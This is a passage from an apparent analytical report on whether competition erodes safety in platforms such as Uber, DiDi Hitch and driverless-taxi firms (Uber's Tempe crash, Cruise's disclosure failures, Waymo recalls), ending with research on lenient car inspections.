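If Nilles is right, that still leaves about 100,000 reports of more serious incidents, eight times the number Uber disclosed. Some of these reports may be false, but Uber employees have acknowledged that victims probably underreport.

| Reports, 2017–2022 | Number | Approximate rate |
|---|---|---|
| All sexual assault and misconduct | 400,181 | 1 in 15,000 trips |
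| Without the 75% Uber calls "less serious" | 100,000 | 1 in 60,000 trips |
| The five categories Uber disclosed | 12,522 | 1 in 480,000 trips |

These rates assume roughly six billion US trips over the six years. Uber prefers to say that 99.9% of its trips occur without an incident of any kind. That figure is of little use to a passenger, because the remaining 0.1% could include a rate of one in 15,000 or a rate ten times as high.

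The totals show widespread harm, but they do not establish that Uber cut corners, or even that an Uber is more dangerous than a taxi, because no central database exists for comparing sexual violence across the industry. Uber's decision to withhold the patterns it had found is stronger evidence of corner-cutting. Attacks were most common late at night and at weekends, on trips that began near a bar. In one presentation, staff warned that publishing trends by day and time could have "serious business implications", including fewer users at peak times. Nilles said the company had not wanted to push people into driving drunk or walking home. Both reasons may have played a part, but the decision denied passengers information they could have used to protect themselves.

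### The measures Uber delayed

By 2016 Uber's data scientists had concluded that safety incidents were rare but predictable. They built a model with 43 predictors, including earlier feedback about a "creepy driver" and the number of bars near the pickup point. The model led to a tool that scored the risk of each pairing of driver and passenger so that Uber could choose a safer match. In a 2018 test in Los Angeles, the tool predicted 15% of sexual assaults on basic Uber trips. An internal presentation a few months later called it potentially the most effective intervention available. Uber did not finish introducing it nationwide until 2022, and a 2024 internal document noted that the system still dispatched trips it had identified as high-risk.

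Nilles replied that the tool can reduce incidents overall but cannot reliably predict whether a given trip will end in one, and the arithmetic supports her. Suppose the tool flagged 1% of trips, and those trips included 15% of the serious assaults that Uber disclosed. A flagged trip would be 15 times as likely as an average trip to end in a serious assault, but the chance would still be only about one in 32,000. Blocking every flagged trip would strand many people who were in no danger. But Uber could have warned the passenger or offered a different driver instead, and Steel reports that the company did not warn passengers about the factors it had linked to attacks.

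Uber also had simpler information in the past reports about its drivers. Incidents were 12 times more likely when the driver already had reports of sexual misconduct, according to The New York Times' *Flagged for sexual misconduct, many Uber drivers stay on the road*. Many such drivers kept working until a passenger accused them of a serious assault. In December 2023 a woman in Houston reported that her driver, who had twice been accused of making inappropriate comments, had raped her. The trip should have taken 22 minutes but lasted about five hours, during which she did not answer three automated messages from Uber.

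Cameras are the clearest case of a safety measure Uber knew about and could have taken. Uber began exploring them in 2014 and found that the possibility of being recorded could deter misconduct even when the camera was off. In 2017 Dara Khosrowshahi, the new chief executive, proposed inexpensive cameras that recorded by default, and employees judged the plan feasible and cost-effective. According to internal communications, Uber decided not to require cameras largely because of its business model. It classifies drivers as independent contractors, which saves it the cost of a minimum wage, overtime and benefits. The more equipment and training it requires, the more its drivers legally resemble employees. Nilles said that privacy and practical problems mattered as much as employment status. Even on her account, protecting the contractor model was part of the reason, so the decision fits the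 definition of corner-cutting quite well.

Uber's delay in letting women choose women drivers is a less clear-cut case. In 2019 it let women drivers in Saudi Arabia choose women riders, and it found in its experiments that matching women with women made rides much safer. In the United States it held back because it feared political controversy and discrimination lawsuits, which it estimated could cost more than $100 million. It approved a pilot in late 2024, postponed it days after the presidential election, and announced tests in three cities in July 2025. Saving money was one motive, but nothing in Steel's account suggests that a competitor influenced the decision.

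### What the courts have decided

In 2018, after a series of scandals the year before, Uber stopped forcing passengers with sexual misconduct claims into private arbitration. This was a costly step towards accountability. By April 2026 the federal courts had consolidated more than 3,300 of the lawsuits that followed, according to KTVU's *Uber heads to 2nd driver sexual assault trial after $8.5M verdict* (2026). The main legal question is whether Uber is responsible for what its drivers do. Lawyers are testing it in "bellwether" trials, whose results help both sides estimate what the other cases are worth.

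The results so far point in different directions:

- In 2025 a California jury found that Uber had been negligent about safety, but that this was not a substantial factor in the assault, according to Best Law Firms' *Uber’s Fight Over Sexual Assault Claims*. Uber therefore owed nothing.
- In February 2026 a federal jury in Arizona awarded $8.5 million to a woman who said her driver had raped her. The jury relied on "apparent authority", the rule that a company can be liable for a contractor if its conduct leads customers to believe that the contractor acts on its behalf, as JURIST's *Uber ordered to pay $8.5 million in bellwether sexual assault case* explains.
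- In April 2026 a jury in North Carolina awarded $5,000 to a woman whose driver had grabbed her thigh. The judge had already ruled that Uber was a "common carrier" under state law, like other companies that offer transport to the public, and so was liable for the driver's action, according to McAvoy (2026), in *Uber hit with $5,000 jury verdict for driver’s creepy behavior*.
- Uber later settled with a Texas woman just before opening statements in the third scheduled federal trial, according to Law360's *Uber Settles Bellwether In Sex Assault MDL Before Trial*.

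Uber has said it will appeal the two verdicts against it. If all 3,300 federal claims were worth as much as the Arizona case, Uber would owe about $28 billion, but if they were worth as much as the North Carolina case, it would owe $16.5 million. When damages are this uncertain, a company can hardly tell how much an assault will cost it or how much it is worth spending to prevent one. The law also varies by state, since Florida and Texas have exempted ride-hailing companies from common-carrier liability.

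In September 2026, an arbitrator awarded $40 million to the parents of a 23-year-old woman who died after her Uber driver pulled over beside a California highway and another vehicle struck her. Fortune's *Arbitrator says Uber was 'vicariously liable' for a driver's negligence* (2026) reports that the arbitrator rejected Uber's argument that it is only a technology platform.

Investors have also sued Uber, though their allegations remain unproven. Claims Journal's *Uber Board Sued Over Alleged 'Serial' Compliance Failures, Sex Abuse Suits* (2026) reports that in June 2026 shareholders accused Uber's management and directors of letting the company cut corners. A month later, three pension funds alleged that executives had played down the number of assaults to collect bonuses tied to safety, according to Jezebel's *New Lawsuit Accuses Uber of Deliberately Downplaying Its Sexual Assault Problem*.

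Uber argues that it should not have to pay for the "extremely rare and unforeseeable criminal acts" of independent drivers. Its figures support the claim that these acts are rare, but the claim that they are unforeseeable is much harder to accept because its own data scientists had called such incidents predictable in 2016, although they meant patterns across many trips rather than the conduct of a particular driver. Uber also cites a 44% drop in reports of serious assault, according to SAN's *Court filings cite 400K sexual misconduct reports; Uber defends safety record*. Steel found that such reports rose from 2023 to 2024, as ridership grew. Uber has not yet published data for those years, but it expects the rate of the most serious assaults to be lower than in 2017.

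### The DiDi Hitch murders

DiDi launched Hitch in June 2015. The service let private drivers share their cars with passengers going the same way, for less than a normal fare. DiDi attracted passengers with subsidised and free rides, and when it tried to reduce the subsidies, the number of trips fell. Huang Jieli, Hitch's general manager, noticed that the mostly male drivers were 10% more likely to accept a woman than a man. She let users see each other's gender and photograph, and tag each other with descriptions, many of them about women's looks. In a 2015 interview she called Hitch "a very sexy situation", and DiDi advertised it with dating and sexual themes.

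In May 2018 a Hitch driver in Zhengzhou killed a 21-year-old flight attendant. Another passenger had already accused him of verbal harassment, but DiDi's customer service dropped the complaint after trying five times to reach him, according to The China Project's *Public outrage at Didi boils over with second passenger killing*. After the killing, DiDi removed the tags and photographs and barred drivers from picking up passengers of the opposite sex after 10 p.m. Several drivers told Caixin Global that the tags and photographs quietly returned shortly before the next murder.

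On August 24, a Hitch driver in Zhejiang province raped and stabbed a young woman on a trip that began at about one in the afternoon, when the night-time rule did not apply. The day before, another passenger had complained that the same man drove her to a remote place and followed her after she got out. DiDi had promised to investigate within two hours but did not. While the victim was in the car, she texted friends for help. One friend said he contacted DiDi seven times, and each time the staff told him they had "no authority" to act. Police waited nearly two hours for information about the driver.

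Stricter screening would probably not have prevented the August murder. The driver had no criminal record and passed DiDi's checks with a genuine identity card and licence, according to Caixin Global's *Beijing Blasts Didi After Another Passenger Killed by Driver* (2018). The China Project reports that, of 50 drivers who had attacked female passengers, at least three had criminal records when they registered. Unless the true number was much higher, most of the 50 would have passed a fingerprint check. Acting on complaints had a better chance of preventing the murder, but it requires staff, and suspending a driver after every complaint reduces the number of cars.

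An employee of one of DiDi's customer-service contractors said that so many complaints came in, many of them false, that individual ones did not get enough attention. A missed complaint could therefore have been an honest mistake. But after the first murder DiDi knew what ignoring a complaint could lead to, and three months later its staff still could not act on a plea for help. If the drivers are right that DiDi also restored the tags and photographs, it reversed a safety measure it had adopted because a passenger had died. DiDi's conduct after the first murder is stronger evidence of corner-cutting than either murder alone.

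DiDi suspended Hitch, which it later relaunched, and dismissed Huang and the head of customer service. Its chief executive and its president apologised and blamed vanity and "breathless expansion and capital". The apology came during a boycott, so it is not a neutral diagnosis, but companies rarely admit that growth contributed to a customer's death. A commentary in Sixth Tone argued that inattentive local officials also played a crucial part.

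### Was it competition, or just growth?

DiDi forced Uber out of China in 2016, after a year-long battle that cost both companies billions of dollars, Fortune (2018) reported. The Hitch murders came two years later, when DiDi dominated the market. This timing does not fit the simplest version of the hypothesis, in which safety is worst when rivals are closest. A DiDi driver also robbed and killed a teacher in Shenzhen in May 2016, during the battle, but a handful of killings can't show whether the risk rose or fell afterwards.

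Uber was dominant too. Lyft, its largest competitor, had about 6% of Uber's US bookings in 2015 and 14% in 2016, according to *Uber and Alcohol-Related Traffic Fatalities* (Anderson and Davis, 2021). Uber rejected mandatory cameras soon afterwards. Its reports of serious assault were still rising in 2024, after it had moved from putting growth above all else to seeking profit and cutting costs.

Competition could still have affected safety indirectly. Uber was competing with taxis too, and in 2014 skipping fingerprint checks gave it an advantage over them. The systems a company builds for fast sign-up during a subsidy war may stay in use long after the war ends. If Uber alone had treated its drivers as employees, its costs would have risen above Lyft's. A company that investors have valued at tens of billions of dollars is under pressure to keep growing even without a serious rival, as Hitch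 was when its subsidies ended.

So there is fairly good evidence that managers at both companies put growth and cost ahead of safety, but only weak evidence that pressure from a rival made them do it. Uber could test whether competition had this effect by comparing how quickly it removed drivers after complaints in cities where Lyft was strong and in cities where Lyft was weak.

### Does ride-hailing cause or prevent road deaths?

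Safety measures that reduce the number of rides could cause road deaths if some people left without a ride drive home drunk. Whether ride-hailing prevents road deaths overall is disputed.

Barrios, Hochberg and Yi (2020), in *The Cost of Convenience*, compared fatal crashes in US cities before and after ride-hailing arrived. Companies launched in different cities at different times, so cities still without the service could serve as a comparison. Deaths and fatal accidents rose by about 3%, among pedestrians as well as people in cars. The researchers favour extra traffic as the explanation. Vehicle mileage, wasted fuel, traffic delays and new car registrations also increased, and the effects were larger in big cities and in places where more people had used public transport or shared cars.

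Anderson and Davis found the opposite with more detailed data. Uber gave them monthly trip counts for census tracts, areas of about 4,000 people, from July 2012 to January 2017. They matched these with the government's record of every fatal crash, and estimated an equation of this form:

chance of a fatal crash = β × ride-hailing + tract effect + month effect + error

The tract effect removes permanent differences between places, and the month effect removes changes that happened everywhere at once. β then shows whether fatal crashes fell more where Uber use grew more. In the main sample, average 2019 levels of Uber use lowered a tract's monthly chance of a fatal alcohol-related crash by 0.043 percentage points from an average of 0.705%, a fall of 6.1%, or 214 lives a year. For all road deaths, the estimate was 494 lives, or 4.0% of deaths in the areas studied. In a revised version of the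 paper, the reduction is 5.4% where Uber operates, according to Marginal Revolution's *Uber and Traffic Fatalities* (2023).

The studies differ mainly in how they measure ride-hailing. Measuring by launch date treats a suburb with a few Uber trips a month the same as a nightlife district with thousands. Anderson and Davis found that launch dates explained less than 3% of the variation in actual use. When they put launch dates into their own equation, some estimates were positive and some were negative, but none were statistically significant.

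The studies also cover different places. Anderson and Davis had no data for New York or Seattle, because those cities publish trip counts that would have revealed Uber's confidential totals. Barrios and colleagues would expect ride-hailing to do the most harm in huge cities where many people use public transport, such as New York. Uber's staff had the final say on what data to release.

I find

Anderson and Davis are more convincing on drunk driving. The reduction in deaths was concentrated at night and on weekends, and it disappeared between 8 a.m. and 5 p.m., when few people drive drunk. The places where Uber later grew fastest also showed no unusual fall in alcohol-related deaths before Uber existed. The results are weaker evidence about the largest cities, where extra traffic could outweigh the benefit. Repeating the analysis with New York's public trip counts would help settle whether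 it does.

Neither result is evidence of corner-cutting. If extra traffic does kill people, those deaths come from having more cars on the road and would occur even if every driver had passed the strictest check. But the size of the benefit matters when choosing safety measures. If Anderson and Davis are right and the effect is proportional, a screening rule that cut Uber's trips by 10% would lead to about 49 more road deaths a year. Suspending the small number of drivers with repeated complaints of sexual misconduct would take far fewer cars off the road.

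## What happened when companies raced to launch driverless taxis?

Driverless taxis are the platform market in this report where the product is itself an AI system. Software steers and brakes the car and identifies which objects ahead are people. As in ride-hailing with human drivers, companies that launched early hoped to win a city's passengers before their rivals arrived.

In March 2018, one of Uber's test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona. In October 2023, a taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, dragged a woman along a San Francisco street. Uber later sold its self-driving unit, and General Motors closed Cruise's taxi business. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, started more cautiously and is still expanding, though regulators restricted it in November 2026.

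### The last six seconds in Tempe

On the night of March 18, 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, away from any crosswalk, when a Volvo running Uber's experimental software hit her at 39 miles per hour. The car's human operator, whose job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency, was streaming a television show on her phone.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's data. The timeline below comes from its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

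| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detected Herzberg, and the software classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | The software switched several times between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | It reclassified her as a bicycle, still outside the car's path |
| 1.5 | It saw an unknown object partly in its lane and planned to steer around it |
| 1.2 | It recognised an emergency and began a one-second pause before acting |
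| 0.2 | It sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown |
| 0.02 | The operator began to turn the wheel |

Each time the label changed, the software discarded its record of where Herzberg had been, so it could not work out that she was moving across the road. It also could not treat crossing the road as a pedestrian's likely goal unless a crosswalk was nearby. Yet Uber used motorised dummies to train its operators to expect jaywalkers, whom the operators said they met routinely.

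### Four decisions that removed protection

Uber's engineers added the one-second pause because they worried about false alarms, in which the car would brake violently for something that wasn't there. The software paused whenever avoiding a collision required very hard braking, and it gave the operator no warning during the pause. It would then brake hard only if that could prevent the collision altogether, not just to make the impact less severe.

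Uber had also set the Volvo's own emergency braking to switch off whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in Herzberg's movements. Its braking system avoided her in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three. The system would have started braking 1.4 seconds before impact, only 0.2 seconds before Uber's software recognised the emergency. Volvo assumed its sensors worked perfectly, but a track test by Thatcham Research, a British car-safety centre, also found that the standard car would have avoided a dummy or slowed sharply.

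Uber had a technical reason for switching the system off. The two sets of radar used the same frequencies, and the brakes could not prioritize between conflicting commands. These problems were solvable with some engineering time. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequency and worked with Volvo on the brakes, and both systems were on when testing resumed nine months later.

In the autumn of 2017, Uber cut the number of operators in each car from two to one, the decision that best fits the definition of corner-cutting. The second operator had logged the software's mistakes and could also watch the road. Uber told investigators that a new tablet had simplified the logging, and that using one operator let it add test vehicles. The remaining operator had to look away from the road to use the tablet.

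People are bad at watching a machine that nearly always works, a problem psychologists call automation complacency. The operator in Tempe had completed the route 73 times, and she looked down towards her phone for 34% of the time the car was moving that night. Uber filmed its operators but seldom reviewed the video. Its occasional checks between April 2017 and February 2018 caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule, and it fired nine of them. So managers knew about the problem and had a way to look for it when they removed the second person.

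The self-driving unit had more than 1,000 employees but no safety division, dedicated safety manager or formal safety plan. The head of operations, who lacked experience in safety management, also did the safety manager's job.

The NTSB found that the operator's distraction was the probable cause of the crash and that Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight contributed to it. It also cited Arizona's weak supervision and Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs.

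### Was Uber reacting to its rivals?

The NTSB attributed Uber's decisions to technical difficulties and an inadequate safety culture, and did not name pressure from rivals as a cause. Its closest reference to a commercial motive was Uber's explanation that using one operator per car put more cars on the road. That explanation is consistent with a race to launch but does not establish that there was one.

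Journalists found more direct evidence. In November 2018 Business Insider reported on interviews with seven current and former employees, who described pressure to catch up with competitors. Managers feared that Uber's new chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, would cancel the project, and wanted to impress him with a smooth demonstration ride. A product document set a limit of one "bad experience" per ride for a later public demonstration. Two days after it circulated, engineers announced by email that they were turning off the car's ability to brake or swerve hard on its own. They cited safety, explaining that sudden manoeuvres could startle other drivers. The change also made the ride smoother, so both safety and comfort could have motivated it.

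Some staff could also earn bonuses for reaching milestones quickly. Uber replied that only a few people had received such bonuses and that it had since ended them. The company acknowledged in its safety report that some of its measures of progress had created "perverse incentives".

Uber's cars were struggling to reach a target of 13 miles between human interventions, far short of Waymo and GM, according to Business Insider's summary of New York Times reporting. Days before the fatal crash, a manager who had previously worked at Waymo emailed Uber executives a warning (Corbett, 2018, *Fatal Uber Self-Driving Car Accident Could Have Been Prevented, Says Former Manager*). He wrote that a car was being damaged nearly every other day and that Waymo might have grounded its whole fleet for weeks over similar behaviour (Cycling Weekly, *Uber warned of self-driving car dangers days before cyclist's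 death*).

Competition probably mattered because it made the unit look slow to the person who could close it. But an impatient chief executive could have created similar pressure without any rivals. If the manager's comparison was fair, Waymo behaved more carefully in the same race, perhaps because it was ahead.

### What Cruise left out

*How GM's Cruise robotaxi bet derailed, turned into industry cautionary tale* (Parker, Guerrero and Melendez, 2025) reports that in 2023 San Francisco was the first city where two rival driverless-taxi companies operated side by side. Cruise tried to expand nationwide quickly, while Waymo was more cautious.

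On October 2, a human driver in a Nissan hit a pedestrian, threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi in the next lane, and fled. The taxi hit her and stopped, but its software wrongly labelled the crash as a side collision, Fortune (2024) reported. The taxi then pulled over with the woman underneath, dragging her about 20 feet and injuring her further.

Any driver might have struggled to avoid the first impact, but a human driver would probably have known a person was under the car and stayed stopped. Cruise's conduct the next day is stronger evidence of corner-cutting than the crash, which is weak evidence alone because a wrong label can be an honest engineering mistake.

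The best account comes from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which GM and Cruise hired to investigate their dealings with officials. Cruise (2024) filed the firm's report with the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates paid rides. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before Cruise briefed regulators on October 3. Staff planned to play a 45-second video and let it "speak for itself". In three meetings, internet problems probably kept officials from seeing the video clearly, and Cruise's staff did not mention the dragging aloud.

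The federal road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), received the full video within hours. Cruise employees said they had discussed the dragging with San Francisco's police, fire and transport departments. Journalists saw only a version that stopped before the taxi hit the woman. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which said it had learned of the dragging from another agency, suspended Cruise's permit for driverless cars on October 24.

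Quinn Emanuel found that Cruise had not intended to deceive regulators, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). The law firm blamed poor leadership, bad judgement and an "us versus them" attitude towards officials. Executives had focused on correcting news reports that blamed the taxi for the initial collision, and left out what the taxi did afterwards. EV InFocus' *Cruise criticism sounds warning to AV industry* reports that the law firm called the suspension a "self-inflicted wound".

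The more lenient parts of this verdict are open to doubt. Quinn Emanuel interviewed 88 current or former staff and contractors but none of the regulators, and it could not determine which video the DMV had seen. It did not examine whether the cars were safe. A commentary from Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society (Stanford CIS, 2024) called Cruise's failure to correct its account to the press a "lie by omission". In November 2024, Cruise admitted in an agreement with federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation. That written report left out the dragging, which cannot be explained by the bad internet connection that may have made the video call confusing.

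### The price Cruise paid

The official penalties were small. Cruise paid $112,500 to the California commission, $1.5 million to NHTSA and a $500,000 criminal fine. These totaled about $2.1 million, roughly 0.02% of the more than $10 billion GM had spent on Cruise. Cruise's settlement with the injured woman was $8 million to $12 million, according to press reports, several times the fines.

Losing the permit did far more damage. Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide. Its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, and nearly a dozen other executives left, and the company cut almost a quarter of its staff, according to WPR's *Driverless car startup Cruise's no good, terrible year*. In December 2024 GM stopped funding the taxi business, citing an increasingly competitive market and the time and money needed to expand the business.

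The New York Times (2023), in *G.M.'s Cruise Moved Fast in the Driverless Race*, reported that insiders blamed Vogt for putting speed before safety to beat Waymo, according to the technology blog Disconnect. Vogt reportedly wanted Cruise to dominate Waymo as Uber had dominated Lyft. But Craig Glidden, who took over as Cruise's president, told The New York Times that Cruise "was really moving fast and other competitors were not", in an interview carried by The Star (2024). If Glidden was right, Cruise was rushing to capture a market it expected one company to dominate, rather than to match a rival's pace. That competitive pressure is different from being undercut on price.

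### How safe is Waymo?

In 2019, Waymo was the only company with a California permit to test without a person in the car, and the NTSB noted that it had not yet begun such tests. Waymo has run driverless taxis around Phoenix since 2020 and in San Francisco since late 2022.

The most detailed comparison with human drivers comes from Waymo's own researchers. Kusano and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*, divided Waymo's crashes by the distance its cars had driven with nobody at the wheel. They compared this with human crash rates in the same cities:

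reduction = 1 − (Waymo crashes per mile ÷ human crashes per mile)

Waymo had 85% fewer crashes with a suspected serious or fatal injury, 92% fewer that injured a pedestrian, and 82% fewer that injured a cyclist. Serious crashes are rare, so the 95% confidence interval for the first figure is wide, from 39% to 99%, though even a 39% reduction would be a substantial improvement.

The researchers work for the company, but it has to report its crashes to the federal government, so outsiders can check much of the data. A study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re supports the same conclusion. Waymo faced two injury claims over 25.3 million miles, compared with about 26 expected for human drivers.

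The study covered too few miles to establish much about deaths. American drivers cause a little over one death per 100 million miles, so average drivers would probably have caused fewer than one over that distance. The comparison also used human crash rates on ordinary streets, which leaves freeways largely untested. Software with a good average record can still have a dangerous flaw. Earlier in 2023, Cruise had reported 54% fewer collisions than human drivers over its first million driverless miles, but that was far too short a distance to reveal how its software would respond to a person under the car.

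### Waymo's troubles in 2026

Waymo has recently grown much faster. *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a December 2025 recall covered 3,067 vehicles, and *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) puts the fleet at 4,488 in November 2026, though another report gives 3,871 for the November recalls. By then Waymo operated in 15 US cities. A recall here usually means a software update rather than a trip to a garage.

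The December recall followed incidents in which Waymo cars passed school buses that were stopped with their red lights flashing. When Waymo filed the recall, it reported no collisions and said it had fully installed the correction by November 17, 2025. On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the correction had worked. Most of the incidents reported to the agency had happened after the correction, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*.

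Something similar happened on freeways. In June 2026, Waymo recalled more than 3,800 cars because they might drive into closed construction zones at speed, according to Dent's *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways* (2026). On November 5, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on Route 101 near San Francisco, according to the Associated Press's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Another tried to pass police officers who were slowing traffic on a different freeway.

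The DMV barred Waymo from California's freeways effective November 11, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo replied that the construction-zone incidents had caused no collisions or injuries (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). It then paused freeway rides in every market, the second time that year it had halted them in California (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Later that month it issued two more recalls, one concerning closed freeway lanes and the other its cars' failure to stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand.

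These failures weaken the idea that Waymo is simply the careful company, but they do not establish that faster growth made it careless. A bigger fleet on more kinds of road will have more incidents even if each car is as safe as before. Comparing violations per million miles before and after each update would help distinguish between these explanations. Either way, if the same fault remains after a recall, the recall did not fix it, even if the company updated every car.

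### Tesla's record is harder to read

Tesla began carrying passengers in its own taxis in Austin, Texas, in June 2025, at first with an employee in the front passenger seat. Most of Tesla's safety record comes instead from driver-assistance software in privately owned cars, which the owner must supervise. Counting those miles as driverless would credit the software with preventing crashes that people prevented.

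Regulators have investigated that software repeatedly. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars because its Autopilot system did too little to keep drivers attentive. Four months later NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall's software update had worked, after cars that had received it crashed. In October 2024 the agency began investigating a more advanced system, Full Self-Driving, after four crashes in poor visibility, one of which killed a pedestrian. A year later it opened another investigation covering about 2.9 million cars, after reports that the system had run red lights and broken other traffic laws.

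Tesla has also disclosed less. In August 2025 NHTSA opened an audit because Tesla had submitted some crash reports months late. The company attributed the delays to a fault in its data collection. Tesla had also asked the agency to keep the written descriptions of its crashes confidential, so outsiders could count the crashes but often could not tell who or what had caused them.

### What made correction possible

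Officials' most powerful tool was a permit they could withdraw. Arizona had required no application from Uber, and state bodies had collected no safety information from developers, according to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*. The governor suspended Uber's testing eight days after Herzberg's death, but nobody had checked beforehand whether the company had a safety plan. California required a permit even for testing with a human operator.

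Suspending a permit can also give the more cautious company an advantage. When California suspended Cruise, Waymo, which had been more cautious, could keep driving in the same city. But California acted only after a woman had been seriously injured, and it suspended Cruise for poor disclosure as well as dangerous driving.

If Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers, withdrawing its permit also carries a risk, because some passengers will go back to more dangerous cars. The DMV limited this risk in 2026 by restricting only freeway driving, where the evidence for Waymo's safety was weakest. The restriction remains until Waymo corrects the problems, according to KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'*.

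Since 2021, NHTSA has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving, which made Cruise's omission a federal offence. Voluntary reporting had worked less well. The NTSB found that by late 2019 only 16 companies had given NHTSA a voluntary safety assessment, although 62 had permits to test in California.

Crash-reporting rules can miss dangerous behaviour that doesn't cause a crash, though, such as illegally passing a school bus. Austin's school district used cameras on its buses to catch Waymo cars doing this. Reporting rules can also create bad incentives. California made companies report how often a human or the software itself ended automated driving, and critics warned that a developer could improve its figures by letting the software continue in riskier situations. In June 2025 NHTSA relaxed its crash-reporting rule, giving companies five days instead of one to report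 the most serious crashes.

It also mattered that the victims were identifiable. Unlike a ghost vendor's cake, a driverless car records where it was and what its sensors detected. Investigators could link Herzberg's death to a particular software version and to decisions Uber had made months earlier. Like the two women hit by Domino's drivers, neither Herzberg nor the woman in San Francisco was a customer.

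Even clear evidence did not settle who was to blame. In 2019 Arizona prosecutors found no basis to charge Uber with a crime over Herzberg's death. The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

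## Does competition cause lower safety, or only under certain conditions?

The platform cases make it hard to separate the effect of competition from the effects of fast growth, weak inspection or bad management. A better test compares many firms that do the same job but face different numbers of rivals. Economists have done this for car inspectors, credit-rating agencies and hospitals, and have also studied whether less profitable airlines have more accidents. None of these is a platform market, so the research can help explain how competition affects quality that customers cannot see, but not how strong the effect is in food delivery or ride-hailing.

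More competition meant laxer car inspections and less accurate credit ratings. In English hospitals, it was associated with more heart-attack deaths in the 1990s but fewer after 2006, when hospitals could no longer compete on price. So whether competition lowers safety depends mainly on what customers want, what they can observe, and whether a firm can win them with a lower price.

### How much a firm spends on quality

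In the 1950s the economists Robert Dorfman and Peter Steiner worked out how much a firm should spend on quality if it wants the largest profit. In its simplest form, the rule is:

share of revenue spent on quality = responsiveness of demand to quality ÷ responsiveness of demand to price

Responsiveness, which economists call elasticity, is the percentage change in sales when quality or price changes by 1%. Suppose a restaurant gains 0.2% more customers when it spends 1% more on ingredients and hygiene, and 2% more when it cuts its price by 1%. It should spend 0.2 ÷ 2, or 10%, of its revenue on quality. If new rivals make customers compare prices more closely, so that a 1% price cut brings in 5% more customers, the share falls to 0.2 ÷ 5, or 4%.

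The share falls because price competition shrinks the profit on each sale. With a price responsiveness of 2, the restaurant keeps 50 yuan of every 100 yuan in sales. At 5, it keeps 20, so a customer attracted by better hygiene is worth much less. Spending on quality per meal falls even further because the price falls too. If everything except quality costs 40 yuan per meal, the most profitable price drops from 100 yuan to about 53, and spending on quality from 10 yuan to about 2.

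But rivalry can also make customers more responsive to quality, since a disappointed diner has more places to go. If responsiveness to quality rose from 0.2 to 0.5 while responsiveness to price rose from 2 to 5, the share would stay at 10%. Theory alone therefore can't settle the question. Gaynor (2006) reaches the same conclusion in *What Do We Know About Competition and Quality in Health Care Markets?* for firms that set both price and quality. The prediction is clearer when a regulator fixes the price above the cost of serving one more customer. Each extra customer is then profitable and firms can't offer discounts, so they compete on quality, and more rivalry raises it.

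The rule covers only quality that customers notice. If diners can't tell a clean kitchen from a dirty one, demand barely responds to hygiene, and the share of revenue worth spending on it is close to zero. This is as true for a monopolist as for a firm with ten rivals. Only the law, the risk of a lawsuit or concern for its reputation would make either pay for a clean kitchen, so competition could lower hygiene only by weakening one of those.

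### When the customer wants a lenient inspector

Many governments require regular car inspections and license private stations to carry them out. The driver of an old car usually wants a certificate more than an accurate test, because failing can mean an expensive repair and most of the harm from a dirty exhaust falls on other people. Stations can therefore compete for customers by being lenient.

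*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million emissions tests from 2007 to 2010 at more than 11,000 facilities in New York State. The state fixed the price of a test at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so stations could not compete on price. Most also repaired cars, which made a loyal customer worth far more than the fee. Drivers whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same station the next year.

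Each additional station within 0.2 miles, or about two city blocks, raised the pass rate by slightly less than 0.1 percentage points, from an average of 93%, so one more competitor led a station to pass about one in every hundred cars that should have failed. The effect is small, and it might arise because stations cluster in neighbourhoods where people look after their cars. The researchers therefore controlled for the area and for each car's model, age and mileage, and looked for patterns that only competition for customers would explain.

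Some stations tested only their owner's vehicles, such as a city's police cars, and so had no customers to lose. Their pass rates did not rise when other stations were nearby. Competition also made no measurable difference for luxury cars, whose owners were less likely than other drivers to switch stations when rivals were nearby.

Differences between older and newer cars also suggest that competition leads to cheating on inspections. An inspector reads faults from the car's own computer, and a dishonest mechanic can erase them beforehand. This also resets several "readiness indicators", which recover only after the car has been driven for a while. The rules allowed two unset indicators on cars from 1996 to 2000 but only one on newer cars, so the trick worked better on the older ones. Each nearby competitor raised the pass rate for the older cars by about 0.25 percentage points and had almost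 no effect on the newer ones. Age may explain part of this difference, because older cars fail more often and so give inspectors more chances to be lenient. Still, together with the results for police cars and luxury cars, the difference makes an innocent explanation unlikely.

Stations in their first year responded to competition about four times as strongly as established ones. The new stations had few regular customers and could not attract any with a cheap introductory offer. Most of the stations that closed during the study had been testing cars for less than two years, so new stations also had little time to build business honestly.

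### What happens when a second station opens

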